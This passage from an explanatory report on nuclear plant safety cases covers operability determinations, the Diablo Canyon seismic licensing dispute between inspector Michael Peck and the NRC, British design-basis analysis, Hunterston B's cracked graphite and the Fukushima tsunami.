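Here *U* is the heat-transfer coefficient, which measures how easily heat gets through each square metre of the tubes. *A* is the area of the tubes, and Δ*T* is the average temperature difference across them. The original calculation used 2,000 watts per square metre per degree, 500 square metres and 40 degrees, which gives 40 megawatts, compared with the 30 megawatts the accident analysis requires.

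One afternoon, an engineer notices that the figure of 2,000 applies to clean tubes, but the tubes in this plant are coated with river deposits. Nothing in the plant has changed. The pumps still run, every past test still counts as a pass, and the plant has never harmed anyone.

Suppose the correct coefficient is 1,600. The exchanger can then pass 32 megawatts, which is still more than 30. The system is operable, but it is nonconforming because its calculation is wrong. The plant can keep running while the staff correct the calculation and decide whether to restore the lost margin.

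With a coefficient of 1,400, the exchanger can transfer only 28 megawatts of heat, and the senior reactor operator should declare the system inoperable unless the staff can find another way to justify relying on it. Suppose the technical specifications allow 72 hours to restore one inoperable train of emergency cooling, and then six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot. If the staff clean the tubes and show within 72 hours that the exchanger now transfers 30 megawatts, the reactor can stay at power. Otherwise they have to start shutting it down.

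The staff might also find a compensatory measure. The original calculation probably assumed the warmest river water the licence allows. At a coefficient of 1,400, the exchanger needs a temperature difference of about 43 degrees instead of 40, so it would transfer enough heat if the river were about three degrees colder than assumed. In winter, they could propose relying on the colder water and declaring the system inoperable if the river reached a set temperature. The NRC accepts similar seasonal reasoning for ventilation, which some equipment needs in summer but not in winter.

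The 72-hour limit applies only if one train has the problem. A wrong coefficient could easily affect both, since the same engineers probably used the same calculation for each. Limits for multiple failures can be much shorter. In one shutdown provision, the NRC gives a plant one hour to reach hot standby, another six to reach hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown.

At every step, the staff compare the exchanger with the 30 megawatts that the accident analysis requires. If the analysts had chosen too mild an accident and the real requirement were 35 megawatts, the staff would still declare an exchanger that transferred 32 operable. Correcting the coefficient would not reveal that mistake.

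### More realistic calculations

Design calculations are deliberately pessimistic, so staff who find a problem can often show that the equipment would still work by calculating more realistically. The NRC allows this within limits. Engineers may use a newer method or computer program than the one in the licence, unless a regulation or licence condition specifies the method. They must show that the method suits the equipment and the fault, and a similar plant's approval to use it isn't enough. If they use a "best estimate" method, which is designed to give the most realistic answer rather than a cautious one, they should compare it with the licensed method to make sure the results don't overstate the equipment's performance.

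Engineers can also use measured properties in place of assumed ones. Concrete is often stronger than the minimum the designers specified, and an operability determination may use the strength measured from test cylinders if there is enough data. For the cracked bracket, engineers could use the tested strength of the steel from its certificates. The assumed earthquake stays the same, but the estimate of what the bracket can bear is more accurate.

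Seismic margin assessment estimates whether equipment could withstand shaking stronger than the safe shutdown earthquake, the design-basis earthquake for the equipment needed to shut the plant down safely. The NRC says the method may be appropriate for showing operability until the plant complies with its licence again. Analysts who use it should apply the newer ground-motion estimates that plants produced after the Fukushima accident. An operability check can therefore use a revised threat, but only because a separate programme has already studied the earthquakes, and the operator on shift still does not have to choose the threat.

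### Running with a known fault

The best argument for allowing a nuclear plant to run with a known fault is that designers build in margin so that the plant does not immediately lose a safety function when quality drops slightly. As the NRC explained in 2015, the technical specifications contain the operating conditions needed to avoid an immediate threat to the public, and a plant with a degraded part can still meet them.

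Shutting down also has drawbacks. In its guidance on when to relax enforcement temporarily, the NRC warns of unnecessary disturbances to the plant and of shutdowns that bring no safety benefit. An unexpected shutdown during severe weather could also put more strain on a damaged electricity grid. If every cracked bracket forced a shutdown, the plant would have many more of these disturbances, and its staff would have a reason to inspect brackets less closely.

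The weak point is that "temporary" had no fixed limit under the 2015 guidance, although a plant that did not fix a fault at the first available opportunity had to justify the delay or risk enforcement action. On the Nimrod, people gradually came to accept fuel leaks as normal. A nuclear plant has better protection against that because its staff must measure the fault against a stated requirement and, under the 2015 guidance, until they have corrected the fault, regularly review their reasons for accepting it. But the protection depends on honest reviews, and several faults can be intolerable together even if each is tolerable alone.

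NRC inspectors check a sample of operability determinations under procedure 71111.15. They focus on the equipment that most affects risk, look for causes beyond the obvious symptoms, and consider whether other faults could undermine a compensatory measure. The NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments*, issued in April 2025, set larger minimum samples than the May 2026 version, which took effect on 1 July. Both versions also count functionality assessments toward the sample. These are similar checks on equipment outside the technical specifications.

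| Site | Minimum per year, 2025 version | Minimum per year, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 15 | 13 |
| Two reactors | 19 | 17 |
| Three reactors | 22 | 20 |
| Vogtle Units 3 and 4 | 9 | 7 |

Inspectors now have to review two fewer determinations at each site, which offsets a new requirement to inspect two temporary or permanent modifications a year. Inspection hours stay the same, at 87 to 113 a year for a site with one reactor, or between five and six hours per item. The proportional cut in determinations reviewed is largest at Vogtle Units 3 and 4, at 22%.

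The trade seems reasonable, since a modification can weaken equipment without anyone noticing a fault. For the new samples, inspectors check whether the change has harmed the design basis or the equipment's ability to perform its safety function. In both kinds of review, they compare the plant with its design-basis documents, so with a larger sample they would catch more misjudgements about equipment but would be unlikely to discover that the documents omit a possible earthquake.

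## What happened at Diablo Canyon when new faults exceeded the design earthquake?

Diablo Canyon's two reactors stand on a seaside bluff midway between Los Angeles and San Francisco. In November 2008, their owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), told the NRC that an unknown fault might lie about a mile offshore. The discovery led to a long argument between the company, the agency and Michael Peck, the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant, over whether the equipment was still operable. They disagreed about which of the plant's existing earthquake analyses the equipment had to pass, though they mostly agreed about how hard the ground might shake.

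### Three earthquakes in one application

Peck set out the history in his dissent, the *Differing Professional Opinion* of July 2013. When PG&E applied to run the plant, its analysts looked at faults within 75 miles and settled on two possible earthquakes: a magnitude 7.25 earthquake on the Nacimiento fault, 20 miles away, and a magnitude 6.75 aftershock of a large earthquake on the San Andreas fault. They calculated a peak ground acceleration at the site of about 0.2 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object.

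The "design earthquake" was the worst that PG&E could reasonably expect during the plant's life. The company then doubled that earthquake's acceleration to 0.4 g. In its application, PG&E presented this "double design earthquake" as the safe shutdown earthquake, the largest credible one for the site.

While PG&E was building the plant, oil company geoscientists found the Hosgri fault a few miles offshore. The NRC wanted the fault included in the safe shutdown earthquake, but PG&E argued that it wasn't active under the NRC's definition. As a compromise, PG&E wrote a separate evaluation to show that the plant could shut down safely after a magnitude 7.5 Hosgri earthquake with a peak acceleration of 0.75 g. The NRC let the company use different methods and acceptance criteria for this evaluation, most of them less conservative than those for the double design earthquake.

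When the NRC issued the operating licence in 1984, the plant therefore had a design-basis earthquake of 0.4 g and a separate analysis of a much larger earthquake. Nobody had to decide how the two were related until someone found a fault that could cause shaking stronger than the first but weaker than the second.

### From the Shoreline fault to the withdrawn amendment

PG&E first estimated that the new fault, later known as the Shoreline fault, would shake the plant less than the earthquakes in its Long Term Seismic Program, a 1988 study of the site's hazards. PG&E concluded that it did not need to evaluate operability. In April 2009, the NRC reached the same conclusion about the shaking in a preliminary analysis, and wrote in its covering letter that the current licensing basis remained valid. By that December, PG&E had located the fault only 300 metres from the plant's water intake.

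In September 2010, Peck and his fellow resident inspector noticed that the fault's possible motions exceeded the double design earthquake and that the Long Term Seismic Program was not part of the design basis. They asked PG&E to evaluate operability, but it declined several times. According to Peck, a PG&E vice president told them that the company and the NRC had agreed to judge new seismic information by the 1988 study alone, and that the agreement had accidentally been left out of the official record. In December, PG&E staff told the inspectors that the new motions were too high to show operability with the methods used for the double design earthquake.

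In January 2011, the company sent the NRC a full reanalysis of the local geology. Peck compared its results with the earlier figures.

| Earthquake | Peak ground acceleration |
|---|---|
| Double design earthquake (the design basis) | 0.40 g |
| Los Osos fault | 0.60 g |
| Shoreline fault | 0.62 g |
| San Luis Bay fault | 0.70 g |
| Hosgri fault (the separate evaluation) | 0.75 g |

All three reanalysed faults exceed the value in the table's first row but fall below the value in the last. PG&E's list of its studies, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant seismic safety reports*, describes the 2011 report as concluding that the largest credible earthquake would not exceed the design basis. Peck read the same report as proof that three faults exceeded it. Which reading is right depends on which row is the correct one to compare the faults against.

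According to PG&E's *Senate Bill 846 Independent Review Team Report*, the company had also applied in November 2009 to renew its licences and run both reactors for another 20 years. In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, it asked the NRC to delay the decision while it did more seismic work.

In August 2011, NRC staff agreed with Peck that PG&E had to evaluate the new information against the design earthquake, the double design earthquake and the Hosgri earthquake, using the assumptions specific to each. In October, PG&E completed an operability evaluation that relied on the Hosgri comparison alone. The company concluded that all the equipment was operable because the new ground motions were smaller than Hosgri's and, in its "engineering judgment", this was enough for the double design earthquake as well.

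That month PG&E also asked the NRC to amend the licence so that the Hosgri evaluation would define the safe shutdown earthquake. In December PG&E sent 66 attachments listing where the Hosgri methods departed from the NRC's review standards.

In February 2012, the NRC recorded a violation because PG&E had not evaluated operability when it finished its reanalysis, but accepted the October evaluation as an "initial basis" for relying on the equipment. A comprehensive evaluation would have to wait until the NRC had approved a method. Peck had already formally objected to this conclusion. On his objection form, the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), he described the double design earthquake as the strongest shaking from any fault within 75 miles. He also argued in his later dissent that the operability rules have no provisional state.

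The NRC asked PG&E to withdraw the amendment request, and PG&E did so in October 2012. Accounts of the reason differ. Peck wrote that the request had not met the NRC's standard for accepting it for review. Sebrosky (2013), in *quick discussion related to withdrawal of Diablo Canyon seismic license amendment request*, reproduced a June 2012 meeting notice in which NRC staff proposed a withdrawal "based solely" on a March 2012 letter in which the NRC had asked plants to reassess their earthquake hazards after Fukushima. Both accounts could be true if reviewers had found gaps in the request and managers preferred a reason that did not require a ruling on them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, which drew on internal NRC emails about the request, concluded that there was "little doubt" Peck was correct.

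The same month, the NRC told PG&E to add the Shoreline fault to its safety report as a "lesser included case" of the Hosgri evaluation. In Peck's view, this gave the company much of what the failed amendment had sought, without the review or public notice an amendment requires. The instruction also left out the San Luis Bay fault, which had the highest of the three new figures, and the Los Osos fault.

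### How a larger earthquake can be an easier test

A plant that passed an analysis at 0.75 g would also pass one at 0.70 g if the two analyses differed only in the strength of the ground motion. The Hosgri and double design analyses differ in several other ways, so passing one does not guarantee passing the other.

Peak ground acceleration measures shaking at the ground, so to decide whether a pipe will hold, engineers have to calculate how much shaking reaches it through the building. A structure loses vibration energy in its joints and materials, which engineers represent with a damping value. The more damping they assume, the less shaking they calculate will reach the pipe. They then add the other loads on the pipe, such as internal pressure and its own weight, and compare the total stress with an acceptance limit.

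The Hosgri evaluation used higher damping values. It also used an allowance called the "tau" effect, which cut the shaking applied to structures by about 20% (Peck, 2015, *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer*). Peck's best example is the replacement steam generators, the large vessels in which the reactor's heat boils water for the turbines. The shaking figures below cover frequencies of roughly 3 to 8.5 cycles a second, the range that generally affects such components most.

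| | Design earthquake | Double design earthquake | Hosgri earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak ground acceleration | 0.2 g | 0.4 g | 0.75 g |
| Shaking at the steam generators | about 4.5 g | about 5.5 g | about 2.8 g |
| Loads added | Pressure, heat, weight | Pressure, accident forces, weight | Pressure, weight |
| Stress limit, as a share of buckling strength | about 1/2 | about 2/3 | about 2/3 |

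Hosgri's ground motion is nearly four times the design earthquake's, but the calculated shaking at the steam generators is less than two-thirds as strong. The acceptance limits then change the order again. Dividing the shaking by the limit, and ignoring the other loads, gives a rough measure of how hard each test is:

- Design earthquake: 4.5 ÷ 1/2 = 9.0
- Double design earthquake: 5.5 ÷ 2/3 = 8.3
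- Hosgri earthquake: 2.8 ÷ 2/3 = 4.2

The design earthquake is the smallest but the hardest test to pass. According to Peck, PG&E's full calculations also showed that it was the most limiting for the steam generators, followed by the double design earthquake.

Other components showed the same pattern as the steam generators. For the control rod drive mechanisms, the double design analysis predicted about twice the stress of the Hosgri analysis. When PG&E bought new reactor heads, some components in the initial design exceeded the permitted stress for both the design and double design earthquakes, but not for Hosgri. The company had to get licence amendments in 2010 to use less cautious damping values.

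A real Hosgri earthquake would normally stress a steam generator more than the double design earthquake would, because its ground motion is stronger. The calculated stress is lower for the Hosgri earthquake because analysts made different assumptions about the building in the two analyses. Either the double design analysis overstates the stress or the Hosgri analysis understates it. If the Hosgri methods are realistic, the plant could be safe and still fail its licensed analysis.

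### Peck's argument

Peck left Diablo Canyon for another Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) post in September 2012 and filed his dissent on 19 July 2013. In an email included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, he explained that he had assumed all the seismic evaluations were correct. He objected to how the agency enforced the design basis, and he thought the same objection would apply equally to flooding or emergency cooling.

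Peck started from the rule that staff must judge operability against the plant's licensing basis. At Diablo Canyon, the safety report named the double design earthquake as the safe shutdown earthquake and included every active fault within 75 miles except Hosgri. The Shoreline, Los Osos and San Luis Bay faults were all active, within 75 miles, and not part of Hosgri, so Peck concluded that their motions belonged in the double design analysis, with its damping values, accident loads and stress limits. He expected much of the equipment to fail, because the original calculations had little margin. He wanted the NRC to shut the reactors down until PG&E showed that the equipment would work or the agency formally granted an exemption.

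Peck would still have let PG&E count spare strength. He gave the example of a pipe weld with a calculated bending load of 120,000 units and a limit of 200,000. If a stronger earthquake raised the load to 190,000, the weld would still be operable. He would also have accepted a test in which a component survived stronger shaking than its specification required. He objected to creating margin on paper by changing the method of calculation. By his account, the Hosgri methods always produced lower stresses from the same ground motion, so they could not pass the NRC's required comparison with the licensed method.

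More broadly, he feared the precedent. If the NRC let a plant show operability independently of its design basis, any owner whose equipment failed the licensed analysis could look for another analysis that the equipment would pass. An operability check loses much of its value if the owner can see the first results and then choose a different event, or a more lenient method of analyzing the same event.

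Peck (2014), in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, stated that he had identified no "immediate or significant" safety issue, although operating outside the design basis reduced the margin of safety. He compared the situation to the sea wall at Fukushima, which a seismologist had identified as too low in 2004. That problem did not seem urgent because a large tsunami seemed unlikely. The comparison is a fair warning about postponing problems that do not seem urgent, but it is less fair to Diablo Canyon because the NRC had reviewed an analysis of a larger earthquake before it licensed the plant.

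### The regulator's case

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) strongest argument was the Hosgri evaluation, which the agency had requested and then accepted after long negotiations over method. According to a document in the NRC's files, staff had treated the Hosgri earthquake as the safe shutdown earthquake since the original licensing. On this account, they noticed at the time that PG&E's safety report gave that role to the double design earthquake, but the company never updated the report. The Hosgri evaluation was still "clearly part of the licensing basis" because the report included it.

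The evaluation also covered the new ground motions. The NRC's own study of the Shoreline fault, finished in 2012, found that the fault would produce shaking at or below the Hosgri level in every scenario the staff analysed. Even Peck agreed that the San Luis Bay motions were slightly below Hosgri's.

The staff also objected to Peck's method on technical grounds. They argued that damping values should match the ground motion being analyzed. A structure's loss of energy depends partly on how much it deforms, so damping values that suit a mild earthquake may be too low for a violent one. If engineers put a 0.70 g earthquake into an analysis whose assumptions suited 0.40 g, the result would have no technical justification. The Hosgri analysis already used assumptions suited to strong shaking.

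Peck accepted that the Hosgri methods fitted the new motions better. He replied that this was a reason to amend the licence, and that the NRC could legally do so or grant an exemption, but it had done neither.

### The decisions of 2014

A panel of three NRC employees reviewed the dissent. The agency's target for such cases was 120 days, but this one took 302, partly because of a government shutdown and a wait for information from PG&E. The agency decided against Peck on 29 May 2014, and he appealed in June.

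*Solid Ground*, an article in the San Luis Obispo County newspaper New Times, reports the panel's findings that the dissent did not reveal "a significant immediate concern" about the plant's seismic safety and that the NRC's staff had followed the right procedures. Another New Times report quotes the panel's explanation that no amendment was required because the Shoreline motions did not exceed levels already evaluated in the plant's design and licensing. The panel also credited Peck with exposing ambiguities in the licence, and acknowledged that the NRC lacked formal guidance on how to evaluate new information about natural hazards, which had led to "differing interpretations". It expected the post-Fukushima reassessment to provide a better framework.

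Mark Satorius, the NRC's executive director for operations, rejected the appeal on 9 September. He thought Peck had defined the licensing basis too narrowly by limiting it to the method for the double design earthquake. He said a meeting on 30 July gave him a "compelling basis" for his decision. By his account, he and Peck agreed at that meeting that the issue did not pose and never had posed an immediate or significant safety concern (NEI Nuclear Notes (2014)).

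That agreement is less decisive than Satorius made it sound, because Peck had not based his case on immediate danger. Press coverage had made this less clear. *Regulators Reject Call for Nuke Plant Shutdown* (Blood, 2014), an Associated Press story, described the dissent as a claim that no one knew whether the plant's equipment could withstand strong shaking from the nearby faults. Saying that the plant was not in immediate danger addresses the public's worry about safety but does not settle whether PG&E needed an amendment.

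Peck then partly conceded, saying he had "apparently" misapplied the licence requirements and operability standards but was "still not 100 percent convinced they got it right", according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Can Take the Shakes, Say New Reports* (2014). He complained to New Times that the agency had told him he was wrong without explaining why. Four months later, in his letter to Senator Boxer, he repeated his full case and argued that the reactors should have shut down. On whether the Hosgri evaluation made the plant safe in practice, he wrote only that its defenders "may or may not be correct".

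### Which specification counted

Both sides argued from a specified earthquake, a stated method and a pass mark, rather than from the plant's operating record, so they could say exactly where they differed. This was an advantage over the cooling pump's safety case, which never mentions earthquakes. It still didn't settle the question, because a design basis includes more than a number for the ground motion.

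Peck has the stronger argument about what the licence required. The safety report identified the double design earthquake as the safe shutdown earthquake. In 2010, PG&E had needed licence amendments to make its new reactor heads acceptable under the original earthquake analyses, even though they already passed the Hosgri analysis. The NRC's staff agreed with Peck in August 2011. PG&E then asked permission to change the definition, which it would hardly have needed if the Hosgri earthquake had already been the safe shutdown earthquake. The request had 66 attachments on differences from the review standards, which seems too many for a clarification, although its title did speak of "clarifying" the safe shutdown earthquake and the company could answer that it was only tidying the record.

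The regulator's case is stronger on whether the equipment would survive, though it has one gap. A passed analysis can substitute for a required one if it is at least as demanding in every respect that matters. The Hosgri evaluation probably meets this condition for shaking from the San Luis Bay fault combined with ordinary pressure and weight, because it used stronger ground motion and the same other loads. The equipment should survive these loads if the evaluation's damping values were realistic.

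The double design analysis, however, combined the earthquake with the forces from an accident such as a burst pipe, and the Hosgri analysis did not. Damping values describe the building and stress limits define what counts as passing, but the loads are part of the threat, so comparing ground motions cannot show that the equipment would survive an earthquake and an accident together. The Hosgri methods predicted so little shaking at the steam generators that the equipment may well have been able to withstand the extra forces. PG&E could have checked by analyzing the San Luis Bay motions and the accident forces together, using damping values suited to strong shaking. This would have answered the staff's technical objection and much of Peck's, though the NRC would still have had to approve the method.

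### Later studies and petitions

On 10 September 2014, within an hour of the NRC publishing the appeal decision, PG&E released another seismic study, which state law required. The study found links between local faults and raised the estimate of the largest expected Hosgri earthquake from magnitude 7.1 to 7.3. Even so, PG&E concluded that shaking from a joint rupture of the Shoreline and Hosgri faults would stay within the 1977 Hosgri ground motions.

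Some estimates of the shaking had fallen, to 0.63 g for the San Luis Bay fault and 0.57 g for the Shoreline fault. Peck attributed this to new equations for how shaking weakens between the fault and the plant. He explained his objection with the product *M* × *A*, where *M* is the strength of the shaking at the fault and *A* is the fraction that reaches the site. If new geology raises *M* by a fifth and a new method lowers *A* by a fifth, the product falls by 4%, and a plant that was qualified for the old figure still passes. The new *A* may well be right, but the pass now depends on it, so a reviewer should compare the new method with the old one separately. In December 2014, NRC inspectors found the equipment operable, but Peck complained that they had not addressed this comparison.

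The environmental group Friends of the Earth took up the same dispute in a petition, arguing that treating the new faults as a lesser case of Hosgri did not ensure an adequate margin of safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017) records that the agency twice invited the group to address its review board, but the group replied in writing instead. The NRC published notice of its decision in April 2017, and the plant kept running.

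In March 2024, the NRC referred a petition to its enforcement staff that asked for the plant to be closed immediately because of the risk that an earthquake would cause a severe accident (Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025)). The petitioners argue that PG&E's 2015 model of the local faults neglects thrust faulting, in which one block of rock rides up over another, beneath the site and the nearby hills. They think PG&E's list of earthquakes is incomplete, whereas Peck had accepted the list and disputed how the company tested the plant against those earthquakes. In discussing the petitioners' concern, the NRC refers to its 2016 review of PG&E's seismic models.

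California has its own review panel. Seitz, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Review of the PG&E "Updated Seismic Assessment, February 2024"*, identified the Hosgri fault as the main source of earthquake hazard at the plant and noted that PG&E had increased the fault's slip rate in its model. A response published by the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) in February reports that the panel prefers a rate of 2.6 millimetres a year and advises giving much less weight to poorer data from other sites along the fault. PG&E had said a year earlier that it was using the higher rate.

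At 2.6 millimetres a year, the two sides of the fault move 2.6 metres past each other in a thousand years, mostly during earthquakes. A faster rate generally means more frequent large earthquakes, so it raises the estimated yearly risk. It would not change the result of an operability check, which assumes the earthquake happens.

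## How do nuclear safety cases choose the threats, and what covers those they miss?

Peck and the NRC disagreed about which earthquakes the equipment at Diablo Canyon had to survive. Engineers use a procedure called design-basis analysis to decide which earthquakes, fires and breakdowns a plant must withstand, and they use other methods to cover the threats it leaves out.

### Design-basis analysis, step by step

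The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its inspectors judge safety cases against *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), last revised in January 2020. In July 2026 ONR released a draft new edition for comment, and it plans to publish the final text by the end of the year (ONR, 2026). The procedure is much the same in both editions.

The analysts first list the initiating faults, which are events that could start a sequence ending in a significant radiation dose. They must consider broken equipment, human error, fires, floods and earthquakes, in every operating state including shutdown. In the current edition, a dose is significant above 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) for a worker or 0.01 mSv for someone outside the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources, so they receive 0.01 mSv in less than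 two days.

They then estimate how often each fault would occur and drop the rarest. A fault inside the plant can come off the design-basis list if it happens less than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards, the cut-off is once in 10,000 years. ONR asks for cautious estimates of natural hazards and best estimates of everything else, which makes up for some of the difference. Records of floods and earthquakes often cover only a few centuries, so estimates of the 10,000-year event are largely extrapolation. Over a 60-year life, a plant has about a 0.6% chance of a flood worse than the 10,000-year flood, and a similar chance for earthquakes.

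Next, the analysts choose a severity for each threat. For floods, they draw a hazard curve, which plots each flood size against how often a larger flood occurs. Suppose the sea at a coastal plant rises above 3 metres once in 100 years, above 4 metres once in 1,000 and above 5 metres once in 10,000. The design-basis flood is then 5 metres plus an allowance for doubt about the curve, say half a metre. If the analysts can't estimate a frequency, they may use a "maximum credible event" supported by scientific evidence.

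The analysts then assume that the flood coincides with any failures it would cause, the worst maintenance outage the plant's rules allow, and the failure of one more component in the safety systems. Engineers call this last assumption the single failure criterion. Suppose one working pump is enough to cool the core. A plant with two pumps would fail the analysis if its rules let staff take one out for repair while the reactor runs, because the other pump might be the component that fails. At a high-hazard plant, analysts can typically ignore combinations of events that have less than about a 1 in 10 million chance of happening in a given year.

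They calculate the outcome conservatively. They give no credit to ordinary equipment that might happen to help, and they count on operators only if the operators would have enough time, information and training. Finally, they compare the calculated dose with a limit, which ONR calls a Basic Safety Level. The draft edition has these limits:

| How often the initiating fault occurs | Dose to a person on site | Dose to a person off site |
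|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Once in 1,000 to once in 10,000 years | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to once in 100,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

Operators should still aim for no significant release at all, with at least one barrier between the radioactive material and the outside world intact.

Analysts could cheat by splitting a fault into pieces that each fall below the cut-off frequency. For example, if a type of pipe breaks once in 25,000 years, they could divide it into ten sections that each break once in 250,000 years. ONR forbids this. It also expects the safety case to list every initiating fault in the design-basis analysis, and says that submissions without such an analysis should be very rare. An operator who offered only a record of harmless running would fall far short of these expectations.

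Two changes in the draft would affect what goes on the list. Operators could base natural hazards on a frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, provided they justify how cautious they are. The draft would also raise the doses that count as significant to 0.5 mSv on site and 0.1 mSv off site, so analysts could leave out more minor faults. The second change matters little for reactor accidents, since 0.1 mSv is about two weeks of ordinary exposure.

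### Choosing an attacker

Frequency cut-offs work badly for deliberate attacks because attackers choose when to strike. They could wait until a pump is out for repair. If they learn that a plant has prepared for five attackers, they can bring six.

Regulators therefore specify attackers' capabilities instead of the frequency of attacks. In the US, NRC staff study intelligence on how terrorist groups train, arm and organise themselves. The agency's commissioners then decide which capabilities to include in the design basis threat, taking into account what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop. Plants do not have to defend against an attack by an enemy of the United States, because that is the government's job. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2007, it also left active defence against hijacked airliners to the government.

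The choice therefore depends partly on what owners can manage. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NRC had removed some weapons from its staff's draft after the industry commented. The auditors thought this made it look as if the agency had chosen a threat the industry found feasible to defend against. Such a limit can be justified if someone else has clearly taken responsibility for larger attacks.

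Plants can test themselves against the attacker they have specified. Teams of mock attackers challenge the guards at each US plant at least once every three years, whereas nobody can stage the design earthquake at a working reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the NRC's June 2026 security proposal would let owners "dramatically weaken" plants' protective measures and was meant to save owners money.

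### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

Hunterston B, on the west coast of Scotland, had two gas-cooled reactors with cores built from thousands of graphite bricks. Channels through the graphite held the fuel and let control rods drop in to stop the chain reaction. Graphite shrinks and cracks after decades of radiation. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), inspectors first saw one kind of crack in August 2014, in an unusually vulnerable brick in Reactor 4, and then in October 2015 among the ordinary bricks of Reactor 3.

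The safety case set an operational allowance of 350 bricks cracked along their length and an upper limit of 700. In March 2018, an inspection of Reactor 3 found more cracking than the allowance, though ONR said it was well within the upper limit. The reactor stayed shut while its owner, EDF Energy, wrote a new safety case.

The control rods had always moved normally. This was good evidence of how they would move while the core was still, but in a severe earthquake the cracked bricks might shift and distort the channels. According to ONR (2020), its assessment of the restart concentrated on whether cracking could obstruct the control rods, the movement of fuel or the flow of cooling gas. EDF had to show that it would not do so in normal operation, during faults or after the design-basis earthquake.

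EDF could not settle the last of these from routine operation. With a cut-off of once in 10,000 years, the chance that Reactor 3 had met an earthquake beyond the design basis between its start-up in 1976 and 2018 was only about 0.4%. EDF therefore combined inspections with computer models of how a damaged core would move. To check models of this kind, engineers at the University of Bristol shook a quarter-scale core on a test platform.

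ONR allowed Reactor 3 to restart in August 2020 and run for about six months. The formal limit was a "burn-up", the total heat the core had produced since it first ran, of 16.425 terawatt-days. According to ONR's assessment report, EDF's new safety case no longer set an operational allowance but kept a limit on the damage the core could tolerate.

The limit that EDF exceeded was only half the damage tolerable under the old case, so exceeding it was a reason to analyse the core again and did not show that the rods would jam. A critic could fairly object that EDF removed the limit after exceeding it, but EDF still had to show that the reactor would shut down after the design earthquake. The weak point was that confidence in the restart depended on the models, which another six months without a large earthquake could not confirm.

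EDF closed Reactor 3 in November 2021 and Reactor 4 in January 2022. ONR's draft principles no longer include any written specifically for graphite in this type of reactor. ONR relies instead on general principles about how materials behave.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the grid supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, just as they had in routine tests. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and the switchgear that distributed their power, and three reactor cores eventually melted.

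The plant's design basis included a tsunami, but a much smaller one. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

| Year | Figure | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Design tsunami in the original licence application | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Revised design tsunami | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Estimate by the owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) | up to 15.7 m |
| 2011 | Water around Reactors 1 to 4 | about 14 to 15 m |

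The first figure was based on waves that reached a nearby port after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. For the 2008 estimate, TEPCO's analysts took a model of an 1896 earthquake further north and moved it off Fukushima. A government panel had concluded in 2002 that a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along that stretch of the ocean trench. TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption, asked a civil engineering society to study it, and built no new defences in the meantime. They gave the regulator the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

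The estimate was close partly by luck, because the real earthquake was much larger than the modelled one. But the analysts had still identified a credible flood level well above the reactors' ground level.

### Does a list breed false confidence?

One objection to specifying threats is that people may come to treat the list as complete. Once a plant meets every requirement, its staff may stop asking what else could happen. At Fukushima, managers could comply with a tsunami height of 5.7 metres while a better estimate was pending further study.

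But people can become complacent without relying on a list, as they did about the Nimrod. A stated figure also helps because someone can show it is wrong. TEPCO's analysts could compare the new estimate of 15.7 metres with the stated 5.7 and see a ten-metre shortfall. If the safety case had said only that the sea had never harmed the plant, the new estimate would not have contradicted it.

Two other Japanese plants on the same coast fared better that day. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake and met a tsunami of about 13 metres, but its builders had chosen ground nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its three reactors shut down safely. At Tokai, the owner was raising a wall from 4.9 to 6.1 metres because the local government had revised its tsunami estimate. The water reached about 5.4 metres. Some came in through an unfinished section and disabled one of three diesel generators, but the other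 two kept running. Three plants are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the problem at Fukushima was too low a figure and a slow response to new evidence, not the practice of setting a figure.

The objection is harder to answer for threats that fall below the cut-off. Suppose analysts correctly leave out 100 unrelated faults, each expected once in 200,000 years. One of these faults would then occur about every 2,000 years on average, so the plant could have a substantial risk that its design-basis analysis does not cover. Analysts can also fail to think of a threat, and no procedure can prove that they have thought of them all.

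### Covering what the list leaves out

ONR acknowledges in its current principles that design-basis analysis alone may not show that a plant is safe enough. It expects operators to add several other kinds of protection, which differ in how much they depend on someone having thought of the threat.

Safety margins cover a listed threat that turns out larger than expected. Suppose the coastal plant has a design flood of 5.5 metres and keeps all its pumps on a floor at 5.6 metres. The plant passes the analysis, but a flood 20 centimetres higher than the design flood could disable every pump at once. Engineers call this a cliff edge. ONR wants them to find it by raising the flood level in their calculations until the plant loses its safety functions. The remedy may be as cheap as moving some switchgear upstairs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sets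 a stricter requirement in *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, its standard for reactor design. Since 2016, it has required equipment that ultimately prevents a large or early radioactive release to have margin against natural hazards more severe than those in the design basis.

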